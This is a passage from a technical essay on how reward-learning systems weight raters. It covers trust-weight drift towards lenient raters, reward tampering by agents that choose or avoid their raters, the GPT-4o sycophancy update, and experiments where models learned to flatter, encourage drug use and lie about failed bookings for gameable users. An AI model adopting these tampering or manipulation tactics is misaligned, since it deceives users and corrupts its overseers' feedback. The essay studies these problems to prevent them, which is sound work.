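In practice, the result depends on the starting point. All raters begin with positive trust, so the side with more influence on the first reward updates determines the sign of the learned reward, and trust in the other side then turns negative. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method depends on reliable raters being in the majority. The walking experiment fits this explanation. Three inverted raters and two reliable ones make the same pattern of choices as three reliable raters and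 two inverted ones would if the goal were to walk as badly as possible. The paper doesn't report the trust values for this mixture, but a reward of 14 is what one would expect if the reward function was learned with its sign reversed.

The same ambiguity arises in crowdsourcing. Ibrahim and colleagues note that, in a simple model with two possible answers, knowing that one particular rater is right more than half the time is enough to resolve it. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the labels.

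The theorem also doesn't quite cover the experiments, because it assumes that raters judge some of the same pairs, and the simulated raters never did. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the trust values still separated correctly. Without shared pairs, only the reward model connects the raters, and it has to generalize from one rater's trajectories to similar ones that another rater judged. If it could assign rewards to each rater's trajectories independently, it could reverse one rater's sign without changing the others.

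### What comparisons cancel and what they leave

Comparisons do solve one problem from the previous section: uniform leniency cancels, because only the difference between two scores matters. In the earlier four-rater coding example, the accurate rater and the uniformly lenient one both score the working program 5 points above the shortcut. If their choices follow the logistic rule, each picks the working program 99.3% of the time. A method that sees only these choices can't tell the two raters apart, and it has no reason to prefer the generous one. (With absolute scores, a separate offset for each rater can serve the same purpose.)

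Selective leniency remains because it changes the difference between the two programs' scores. The selectively lenient rater scores the shortcut 1 point higher and picks the working program only 27% of the time. A lower trust value describes well the behaviour of the weakly discriminating rater, who scores the working program 1 point higher and picks it 73% of the time.

A single trust value can't describe a selectively lenient rater, who may judge two honest programs as well as anyone and go wrong only when one is a shortcut. If most pairs contain no shortcut, the rater earns high trust, which then also applies to their judgments of shortcuts. Hosseini and colleagues list the use of one value per rater as a limitation of their method. They tested only raters who were wrong everywhere or at random, so their experiments don't show how the method handles a rater who is wrong about one kind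 of output.

### A majority with the same leniency

When most of the raters are lenient towards the same shortcut, joint estimation can certify them as the reliable ones. Take five raters and a policy that uses the shortcut in a fifth of its attempts. If each pair contains two independent attempts, 32% of pairs set honest work against a shortcut. On those, three lenient raters always choose the shortcut and two strict raters always choose honest work. On all other pairs, everyone is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Applying Dawid and Skene's method, with a majority vote as the first answer key, gives these invented raters the following grades after one pass:

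| Raters | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three lenient | 61% | 93% |
| Two strict | 93% | 61% |

The majority vote marks every shortcut as the better answer, so the strict raters appear to be wrong on 32% of the pairs. With these grades, the next pass puts the probability that the shortcut is better at 99.9%, although the raters split only three to two. Further passes barely change the estimates. If the method starts from the strict raters' answers instead, it settles on the correct grades. But that solution fits the labels less well, so an engineer who tried several starting points and kept the best fit would choose the wrong solution.

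TriTrust-PBRL should fail here for a similar reason. Its first reward updates count all five raters equally, so the shortcut gets the higher reward, and the lenient raters' choices then match that reward more often than the other raters' do. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Hosseini and colleagues didn't test a lenient majority.

Whether the danger is realistic depends on how often raters make the same mistakes. AI judges often do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, to choose between pairs of answers with known labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the panel carries as much statistical information as

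$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, which is about 3.5 for this panel of ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the corresponding figure for its own panel at 2.0 to 2.4, and found that the best single judge outperformed the panel.

More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers didn't help much, since judges from different companies were about as correlated as three versions of Gemini. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.07.

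These results concern errors of every kind, so they don't show how much of the overlap is leniency. Some of it may come from wrong reference labels, because three accurate judges would all appear to err on the same mislabelled pair. *CARE* (2026) identifies verbosity and formality as possible causes, since they can influence all the judges on a panel at once, and notes that standard aggregation methods typically assume no such common factor exists. *JABER* (2026) addresses this by keeping two explanations for agreement open as new judgements arrive, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias.

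### Reliability-weighted preference optimisation

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies Dawid and Skene's approach to training language models. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It estimates how often each annotator gives the right label in each of the three cases, then averages these rates into a reliability score.

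The method infers the "right" label from the annotators themselves, so the score measures agreement with a weighted consensus. The paper describes the inferred preference as a statistical summary of conflicting annotations and doesn't claim it is the one objectively correct answer. That is a reasonable aim when people's tastes differ, but it means a high score can't show that an annotator sees through shortcuts.

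RGPO also trains less strongly on pairs where annotators disagree. It sets ties aside, weights the remaining votes by reliability, and computes a consistency score that is 1 for unanimous votes and 0 for an even split. In the five-rater example, the lenient raters would hold about 70% of the weight, and the consistency score for a shortcut pair would be about 0.11. In its simplest form, RGPO's rescaling turns this into a training weight of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. The strict minority therefore weakens the training signal, but the model still learns to prefer the shortcut. If all five raters were lenient towards the shortcut, the pair would get a weight of 0.88.

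The experiments used 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators in MultiPref and 11,824 comparisons from part of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so RGPO treated each of the six positions in its lists of annotations as a separate annotator. Three of these positions had higher average scores than the others. RGPO uses the difference between the scores for two answers, so a general tendency to give high scores would cancel out.

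On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6% when combined with direct preference optimisation, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving contested pairs out of training. RGPO drops ties, and the share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. An AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so learning a preference that the judge shares with the annotators could count as an improvement.

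### When the policy produces the next comparisons

So far, the labels have come from a fixed mix of outputs. In many systems, including PEBBLE and TriTrust-PBRL, the agent trains on the current reward, and raters then compare its new behaviour. An early mistake about which raters to trust can therefore change which behaviours they compare next.

In the five-rater example, the fitted reward favours the shortcut, so the policy takes it more often. When shortcuts make up half of its attempts, half of the new pairs contain one shortcut and one honest program. Grading the raters on the new pairs alone would give the lenient ones an estimated accuracy of about 95% and the strict ones about 45%. The strict raters' estimate falls below 50% whenever the policy takes the shortcut between roughly a third and two-thirds of the time. Below 50%, their votes count against whatever they choose, even on ordinary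 pairs, where they are right 90% of the time. Including the older labels would slow the fall in their estimated accuracy.

If the policy starts taking the shortcut almost every time, most new pairs compare one shortcut with another. The two groups agree again, and the strict raters' estimated accuracy recovers. But by then few pairs contain any honest work, so the new labels can do little to correct the reward.

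The walking-robot experiment may show such a loop. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one inverted, the final reward was 829 after 5,000 labels but only 66 after 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can misdirect data collection and make later feedback less useful. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by giving the same raters a fixed set of trajectories to compare.

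## Choosing one's raters as reward tampering

An agent in such a loop has some control over its own reward function, because its work affects which raters it will trust. So far, this control has been a side effect of the updating rule. But if the agent gets more reward once trust has shifted to lenient raters, training can also reinforce the behaviour that caused the shift.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Its running example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent. The parent's answer determines whether the child will be rewarded for becoming a banker or for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 in the first case, while becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 in the second.

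Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who maximises reward will ask the mother if her answer lets it earn more reward. It learns nothing from her answer, and has chosen its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

### When an agent can steer what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues describe a reward-learning process *ρ* by the probability it gives to each reward function *R* after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. The agent doesn't know which environment *μ* it is in, so it starts with a prior *ξ* over the possible environments. In this example, the environments differ in what each parent would answer.

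A process is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the environment fix the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it. Formally, there must be a distribution *η* over reward functions for each environment (not the learning rate *η* of the earlier sections), such that for every *R* and *h*

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The agent's history affects only the last factor, which is what it has learned about its environment.

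A process is **unriggable** if the agent cannot shift its expected result. The expected reward function after a history is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if, from any point *h*ₘ in an episode, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy *π*. Otherwise it is **riggable**. The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the parents would say:

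| What the parents would say | Expected reward after asking the mother | After asking the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, with even odds of either | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career, independently, with even odds | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

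If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't change the odds of either career by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the career still depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the family determines it.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best policy. The counterpart may require a larger set of environments and strange reward functions. In the example of the independent parents, the reward function for a family in which both parents say "banker" would be one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

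An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The process is unriggable because the chance of a reward for white winning is one half either way. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

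Something similar could happen with a rota of raters. Suppose hard and easy tasks are equally common, and a lenient rater grades the easy ones while a strict rater grades the hard ones. If an agent swaps the raters in advance, each still grades half the tasks, but the lenient one now grades the hard tasks.

### Accepting a sure loss

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidate reward functions would make its best policy accept a guaranteed loss, meaning that at some point another policy is certain to do better whichever candidate applies. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two candidates becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

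Their example takes 1 off both rewards if the child asks the mother:

| | Under the banker reward | Under the doctor reward | What the child actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward, but the child still asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. With an unriggable process, the best policy never chooses an option that is worse under every reward. The theorem shows only that some relabelling of the rewards would make a riggable agent accept such a loss, so the agent may never do so under its actual rewards.

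The three raters from earlier can produce the same result. A gives honest work 0.70, while C, the lenient rater, gives it 0.90 and the shortcut 0.95. Suppose every rater deducts 0.2 for padding, and a router sends ordinary work to A and heavily padded work to C. The agent gets 0.70 for unpadded honest work and 0.75 for a padded shortcut, so it submits the padded shortcut, even though each of the three raters would score the unpadded honest work higher if they rated both.

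### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also implemented the parent example in a small gridworld, where the agent moves one square at a time. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is the average of the two candidate rewards.

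They trained the agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated each training 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A comparison agent's reward followed whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her. These are the values of the policies that the agents learned:

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Its true value | Comparison agent |
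|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either career, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same career, with even odds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker", the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother, hears the answer its training taught it to expect, and walks back. It makes five moves instead of one because the money counts in full only after she has answered.

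When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent never asks. An answer would limit its reward to at most 1, while without one the mixture still includes half of the banker reward. The agent takes the money and values this at 4.9, although the true value is −0.1. An agent that avoids a strict rater benefits in the same way, because it avoids an assessment that could lower its reward.

When the parents are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and in those cases the agent incurs a penalty for its moves and gets nothing of value.

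### Where trust weights fit among kinds of tampering

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. An agent that games its reward exploits a flaw in the process that produces it, while an agent that tampers changes the process. It can tamper with the reward function, with the feedback that trains the reward function, or with the reward function's input. A coding agent with learned trust weights could do all of these:

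| What the agent does | Kind |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut because a trusted rater likes it | Reward gaming |
| Edits the file that stores the trust weights | Tampering with the reward function |
| Picks its raters, or picks work that raises trust in the lenient one | Tampering with the feedback |
| Shows the raters a forged test log | Tampering with the input |

The trust weights are part of the reward function, since the reward is a weighted sum of scores. But the agent learns these weights from a record of past scores, which is a form of feedback. Choosing one's raters is therefore mainly feedback tampering, which in turn changes the reward function.

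Everitt and Hutter look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects. An agent can influence only the effects of its actions, and it gains only by influencing the causes of its reward. Any variable on a path from an action to the reward is therefore a possible target for tampering, unless it affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions. In that case, the agent gains only by making the variable more informative.

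With learned trust, the agent's actions are meant to affect its reward through the work it produces and the scores raters give that work. The same scores also enter the record, which affects the trust weights and, through them, later rewards. If the agent can choose who grades its work, that choice affects the record too. The agent can use these other effects to increase its reward without doing better work.

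One of Everitt and Hutter's examples has a rater much like C. An agent can move rocks and diamonds to a goal area, and the user may like or dislike either kind of object. The agent can ask an expert, who reports the user's preferences correctly, or a fool, who is "always happy with anything" and so approves of both. The agent's reward model treats either answer as correct, and the agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool.

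For example, suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the user is equally likely to value each at +1 or −1. An agent that asks the fool moves both and earns a reward of 2, but the user gets an average value of 0. An agent that asks the expert moves only what the user wants, so it earns an average reward of 1 and the user gets an average value of 1.

### From parents to raters

Choosing whom to query is the most direct counterpart of asking the mother. In the three-rater example, C needed about 58 rounds to gain enough weight for the shortcut to yield more reward than honest work. An agent that can send all its work to C gets the same result immediately, without any change in the trust weights. Everitt and Hutter imagine a more extreme case where an AI that runs a city learns to submit citizens' feedback itself and approves all of its own actions.

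An agent can also avoid raters. Everitt and Hutter consider a version of their example in which the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it feedback. An agent that plans for changes in its reward function but judges them by its current one runs from both. If the fool catches it first, it runs only from the expert afterwards. A coding agent that already trusts C might likewise stop asking A for reviews, or submit its work when A is away.

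Even if the agent cannot choose who grades it, it can shape the record by choosing which work to submit. In the earlier example with three lenient and two strict raters, the strict raters looked worse than chance when shortcuts made up between about a third and two-thirds of the agent's attempts. An agent whose reward depended on discrediting them could aim for that range. It would not need to deceive anyone or change the stored weights, since every rater would still give an honest opinion of what they saw.

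### Asking what the raters would have said

The comparison agent in the gridworld uses a general method for making any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. The method instead tells the agent to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this no longer affects the reward it has to maximise.

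The designer picks a default policy *π*, and the agent's reward follows what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

In each environment, the default policy produces certain histories, and each history leads to certain reward functions. The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the agent cannot influence the result. In the gridworld, the default policy walked straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

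That choice matters because the method prevents the agent from choosing its judges but still relies on the designer to choose them well. The mother was also the parent who gave the better-paid answer. If she had been wrong, the comparison agent would have pursued the wrong career without asking. A default policy that sends all work to C would fix C's scores as the standard in the same way. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the default policy could come from training in an isolated simulation, up to a reasonable but less than human level of skill.

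The agent also has to predict feedback on work it never did. Everitt and Hutter think it could learn to do this if the causes of the feedback are stable and work the same way under both policies, though this may take a lot of computation. An agent with human raters would have to model how each rater would have scored the default policy's output.

They also describe a more direct approach, in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed true reward. An agent that knows the fool approves of everything would learn nothing from the fool's approval, so it would have no reason to ask. But the agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from its data how likely each kind of feedback is for each possible true reward. The designer has to specify this. If the designer wrongly makes the expert and the fool equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers. Joint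 estimation has a similar problem, because one couldn't tell from the raters' choices alone which side was right.

Both approaches leave the agent with a reason to seek information. This is usually welcome, but the agent could go too far, for example by forcefully interrogating the user about their preferences.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with ordinary practice, since an engineer who discovers a careless rater will want to lower that rater's weight immediately. If the agent's behaviour can affect what the engineer discovers, it can also affect the weights.

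### What tampering requires and drift does not

Drift requires only a rule that gives more trust to raters who award more reward. In the three-rater example, rater C's weight grew even when the agent did only honest work.

*Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) shows how such a rule can settle on one source. In its gridworld, a student takes advice from one of five teachers, each trained with a different combination of goal reward and step penalty. A fixed rule picks the teacher with the highest cumulative reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it picked the same teacher 93.16% of the time. That teacher had been trained with the lowest goal reward, 5, and a step penalty of 0.05. The rule picked the teacher trained with the highest goal reward, 100, and a step penalty of 0.1 only 1.49% of the time.

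Mesto and Cruz explain that a student fails often at first, so a teacher with small penalties builds an early lead. The rule then picks that teacher more often, which adds to the lead. This can't be the whole explanation, because another teacher had an even smaller penalty, 0.01, and a higher reward for reaching the goal. The teachers also advise on actions instead of scoring them, so the experiment is only an analogy for learned trust in raters. It still shows that a choice of teacher can become entrenched without the student planning it.

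Tampering, by contrast, requires a policy that gets credit for later changes in the weights. The agent doesn't need foresight or any concept of a rater for this. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action and updates each estimate using the estimate for the next situation. In the gridworld, the reward for reaching the money therefore raises the estimated value of the first step towards the mother, and the agent learns to make the detour by trial and error.

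The earlier variant of the three-rater example, in which C gives honest work only 0.40, separates the two effects. At equal weights, honest work earns 0.567 and the shortcut 0.483. If the agent does only honest work, C loses weight, but persistent shortcuts raise it. With trust updated at a rate of 0.1, the totals are:

| What the agent always does | C's weight after 100 rounds | Total reward after 10 rounds | Total reward after 100 rounds |
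|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 3.5% | 5.7 | 62.5 |
| Shortcut | 99.8% | 5.4 | 83.8 |

A policy has no reason to start taking shortcuts if it gets credit only for each round's own reward, but it does if it gets credit for all 100 rounds, because the total reward from shortcuts overtakes the total from honest work after 18 rounds. After six shortcuts in a row, C has so much weight that a shortcut earns more reward than honest work even within a single round, and ordinary training will then reinforce it. Unlucky exploration could therefore start the same process even if the policy gets no credit for later weights.

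Whether a policy gets credit for changing the trust weights depends on how its developers train it. GRPO, the method described earlier, compares several answers to the same prompt. If the trust weights stay fixed while the answers are scored, an answer's effect on later weights doesn't enter the comparison. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the algorithm or the training regime can reveal it. For example, developers might train an agent on projects that last many rounds, update the trust weights after each round, and reward the agent for the whole project. The agent would then get credit for changing the weights. Developers can also deliberately withhold this credit, as in the current-reward-function optimisation that Everitt and Hutter discuss and the decoupled approval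 in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020).

An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Everitt and Hutter use incentives to indicate what agents would do in the limit of increasing capability, and note that in practice the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed also affect what an agent does.

Planned tampering might look slightly different from drift in a log of rewards. When the agent in the last example switches from honest work to shortcuts at equal weights, its combined reward drops from 0.567 to 0.483 and doesn't pass its old level until the ninth round. Drift under a fixed policy doesn't produce this dip, but random exploration does, so an engineer would also need to check whether the agent keeps choosing the option with the lower reward under the current weights.

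## What trained systems have shown so far

No published experiment appears to show a large model's learned trust weights shifting towards lenient raters during training. Showing this would require a training run that learns weights over several raters, includes a rater known to be lenient, and records both the weights and the true quality of the work. Published runs have some of these features but apparently never all of them. Developers may have seen the drift in runs they didn't publish.

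Even the small simulations did not test whether an agent's learned trust drifts towards lenient raters. Ghasemi and Crowley tested agents in communities where 80% of the raters were biased, but neither their standard agent, which averages the scores, nor Epistemic Source Alignment learns trust from reward.

### Methods that learn reward weights

The closest match is the LASeR baseline that learns a weight for each reward model by the multiplicative rule. Nguyen and colleagues added it as a possible protection, because equal weights might let the language model exploit a weak reward model. The results mildly support this idea. With Mistral-7B, average accuracy on the three reasoning benchmarks was 58.03% with learned weights and 57.22% with equal weights. The difference with Llama-3-8B was smaller but in the same direction.

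A strong drift towards a bad rater would probably have lowered these figures. However, they measure the finished models, not how the weights changed during training. All four reward models were also strong performers from a public leaderboard, and nobody had deliberately included a lenient one.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded which reward models LASeR's bandit chose. On a collection of real user requests, it used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen for creative writing, and it used Qwen roughly half the time for mathematics. These choices fit the models' leaderboard scores, where Qwen was nearly 40 points behind the other two on chat and 15 to 20 points ahead on reasoning. Trust learned from the training loss therefore followed competence, at least among raters that were all designed to measure quality.

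Another test used automatic metrics instead of reward models. Adding metrics that agree poorly with human judgement lowered LASeR's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by only 0.13 points, compared with 2.15 points for a baseline that used the metrics in a fixed order. However, these added metrics are more like weakly discriminating raters than selectively lenient ones, because they don't consistently reward any particular shortcut.

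Other methods learn weights for several rewards without treating the rewards as raters. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses an exponential update like Hedge's, but it gives more weight to objectives that have more influence on the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. If rewards are bounded, the ratio between any two weights stays bounded throughout training, unlike under the reward-based rule. A rater who scored everything alike would have little influence on a normalised gradient, so this method should not favour that rater, but one with a strong preference for shortcuts might still gain weight.

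*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on seven chess subtasks, using a rule that moves weight away from easily earned rewards. Each subtask starts with a weight of about 0.143. The model soon learned to tell whether a move gives check, and that subtask's weight fell to its minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. Predicting the best continuation earned less than 0.05 in reward, and its weight rose to 0.24 by step 300.

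Applied to raters, this rule would lower the agent's trust in a lenient one, since generous scores would look like a task the agent had already mastered. It would also give the most trust to a rater who marked everything down, whether or not the work deserved it. This risk is small in chess, because the rules of the game or a chess program can determine the right answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

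The best-known case of a reweighted reward going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

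A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

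As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 above the candid one. The flattering answer earns more reward once the thumbs signal has over 40% of the weight, even though the primary signal's scores have not changed. OpenAI does not give the actual weights in either account.

The episode is evidence only about the last stage of the drift, when a lenient source has enough influence to change what the policy learns. It doesn't show that weights drift by themselves, because OpenAI presents the choice of signals as its developers' decision and neither account mentions an algorithm that learned the weights. The explanation is also tentative, since OpenAI calls it an early assessment, changed several things at once, and reports no comparison run without the thumbs signal.

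The decision to release the update more closely parallels outcome-based trust. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

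The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training, and OpenAI's A/B tests count the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. Users had gained influence over training, and OpenAI then took their approval as a sign that the training had gone well.

### Users who are easy to please

OpenAI's account doesn't separate users who reward flattery from users who don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made this distinction in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the latest version of the model and rated some conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model then trained on these ratings using a method that needs only single responses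 labelled good or bad.

The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. At first every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under this training.

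In the therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users gameable, so that only those users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Another language model wrote each user's background, which implied that the gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify and encourage them while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares. It also persisted when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could learn to identify them from other cues.

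In the three-rater example, the lenient rater needed extra weight because A and B penalised the same shortcuts. Here each user rates only their own conversation, so the other 98% never see the harmful replies and can't mark them down. The gameable users therefore need no extra weight. Giving their ratings less weight would shrink the reward for harmful replies, but those replies would still earn a higher reward than good advice in the same conversations as long as the weight stayed positive.

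Williams and colleagues' setup had no trust weights. The policy instead changed its behaviour to suit the rater, so the experiments don't show whether learned trust would move towards gameable users. They do show that a policy can identify lenient raters from cues in the conversation, which an agent would need to do before it could choose its raters deliberately.

This ability matters less if the agent has no information about who will grade it. Williams and colleagues point out that this is usually the case with paid annotators, so a model can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them.

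The experiments also provide little evidence about planned tampering. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much. All the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the approval these users gave was unrealistic in some settings, but argue that it is enough if a small minority of real people respond this way.

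Adding a second judge often reduced the harmful behaviour. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before the model trained on them. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Both the users and the second judge tended to accept this.

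Standard tests missed much of the change, and an average over all users can hide what happens to a few. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations but made the model look safer on the benchmarks.

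### Training against AI judges

A policy trained against several AI judges at once might get most of its gains from the most permissive one, but no published run seems to measure this directly. Most of the relevant experiments train a policy against one judge and use others only to check the result.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. An AI verifier decides which criteria each answer meets, and the policy trains on its decisions. A separate reference panel judges the same answers but doesn't affect training. The experiments compare two verifiers. In earlier tests on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 92% of the time.

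When the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini, its reward from that verifier rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger verifier reduced the problem, but the panel still rejected some of the newly credited criteria.

These runs had no trust weights, but the widening gap suggests how trust would have shifted. Suppose a reward-based rule had divided trust between GPT-4o-mini and the panel during this training, and both had scored on the same scale. The weaker verifier's lead would have grown as the policy learned to exploit it, as C's did in the three-rater example. The experiment supports this part of the argument, though the policy was trained only on the weak verifier from the start.

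*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against separate judges that did not change during training, and found that, within a model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) illustrates that a loophole in a judge does no harm until the policy finds it. Its 24 core runs combine four judges, two sets of problems and three random seeds, and in each run a single judge supplies all the reward. As a check, the researchers also built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The policy began to exploit this judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But a policy that had not been prepared with examples of the loopholes produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit the judge. Under a reward-based trust rule, a judge like this could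 gain weight for its generosity long before its loophole affected the policy.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports results with an actual jury, but they concern excessive doubt rather than leniency. Policies learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because their judges doubted answers of that kind. Combining judges into a jury did not remove a doubt that its members shared. Shared leniency might survive in the same way, but these results don't show what happens when one judge is much more permissive than the others.

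### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would train the same policy repeatedly on the same tasks, such as programming problems, and change only how it weights its raters. Two raters would be reasonably accurate, and the third would be a copy of one of them with a planted leniency. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that planting such a bias is feasible. In its testbed, a judge was biased towards either certain words or answers that praise themselves. In both cases, the reward from the biased judge kept rising while the reward from a clean judge fell or levelled off. In two other settings, the policy did not exploit the planted bias, so a pilot run would have to confirm that the policy can learn to exploit the chosen leniency.

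The main comparison would be between the first two rows of this table, and the other two would help to explain any difference.

| Trust weights | Planted rater | Result expected if the drift occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | Selectively lenient | Honest work keeps earning more |
| Learned from the raters' rewards | Selectively lenient | The planted rater gains weight, then true quality falls |
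| Learned from the raters' rewards | Uniformly lenient | The planted rater gains weight, but true quality holds up |
| Replayed from an earlier learned run | Selectively lenient | True quality falls, although the policy cannot affect the weights |

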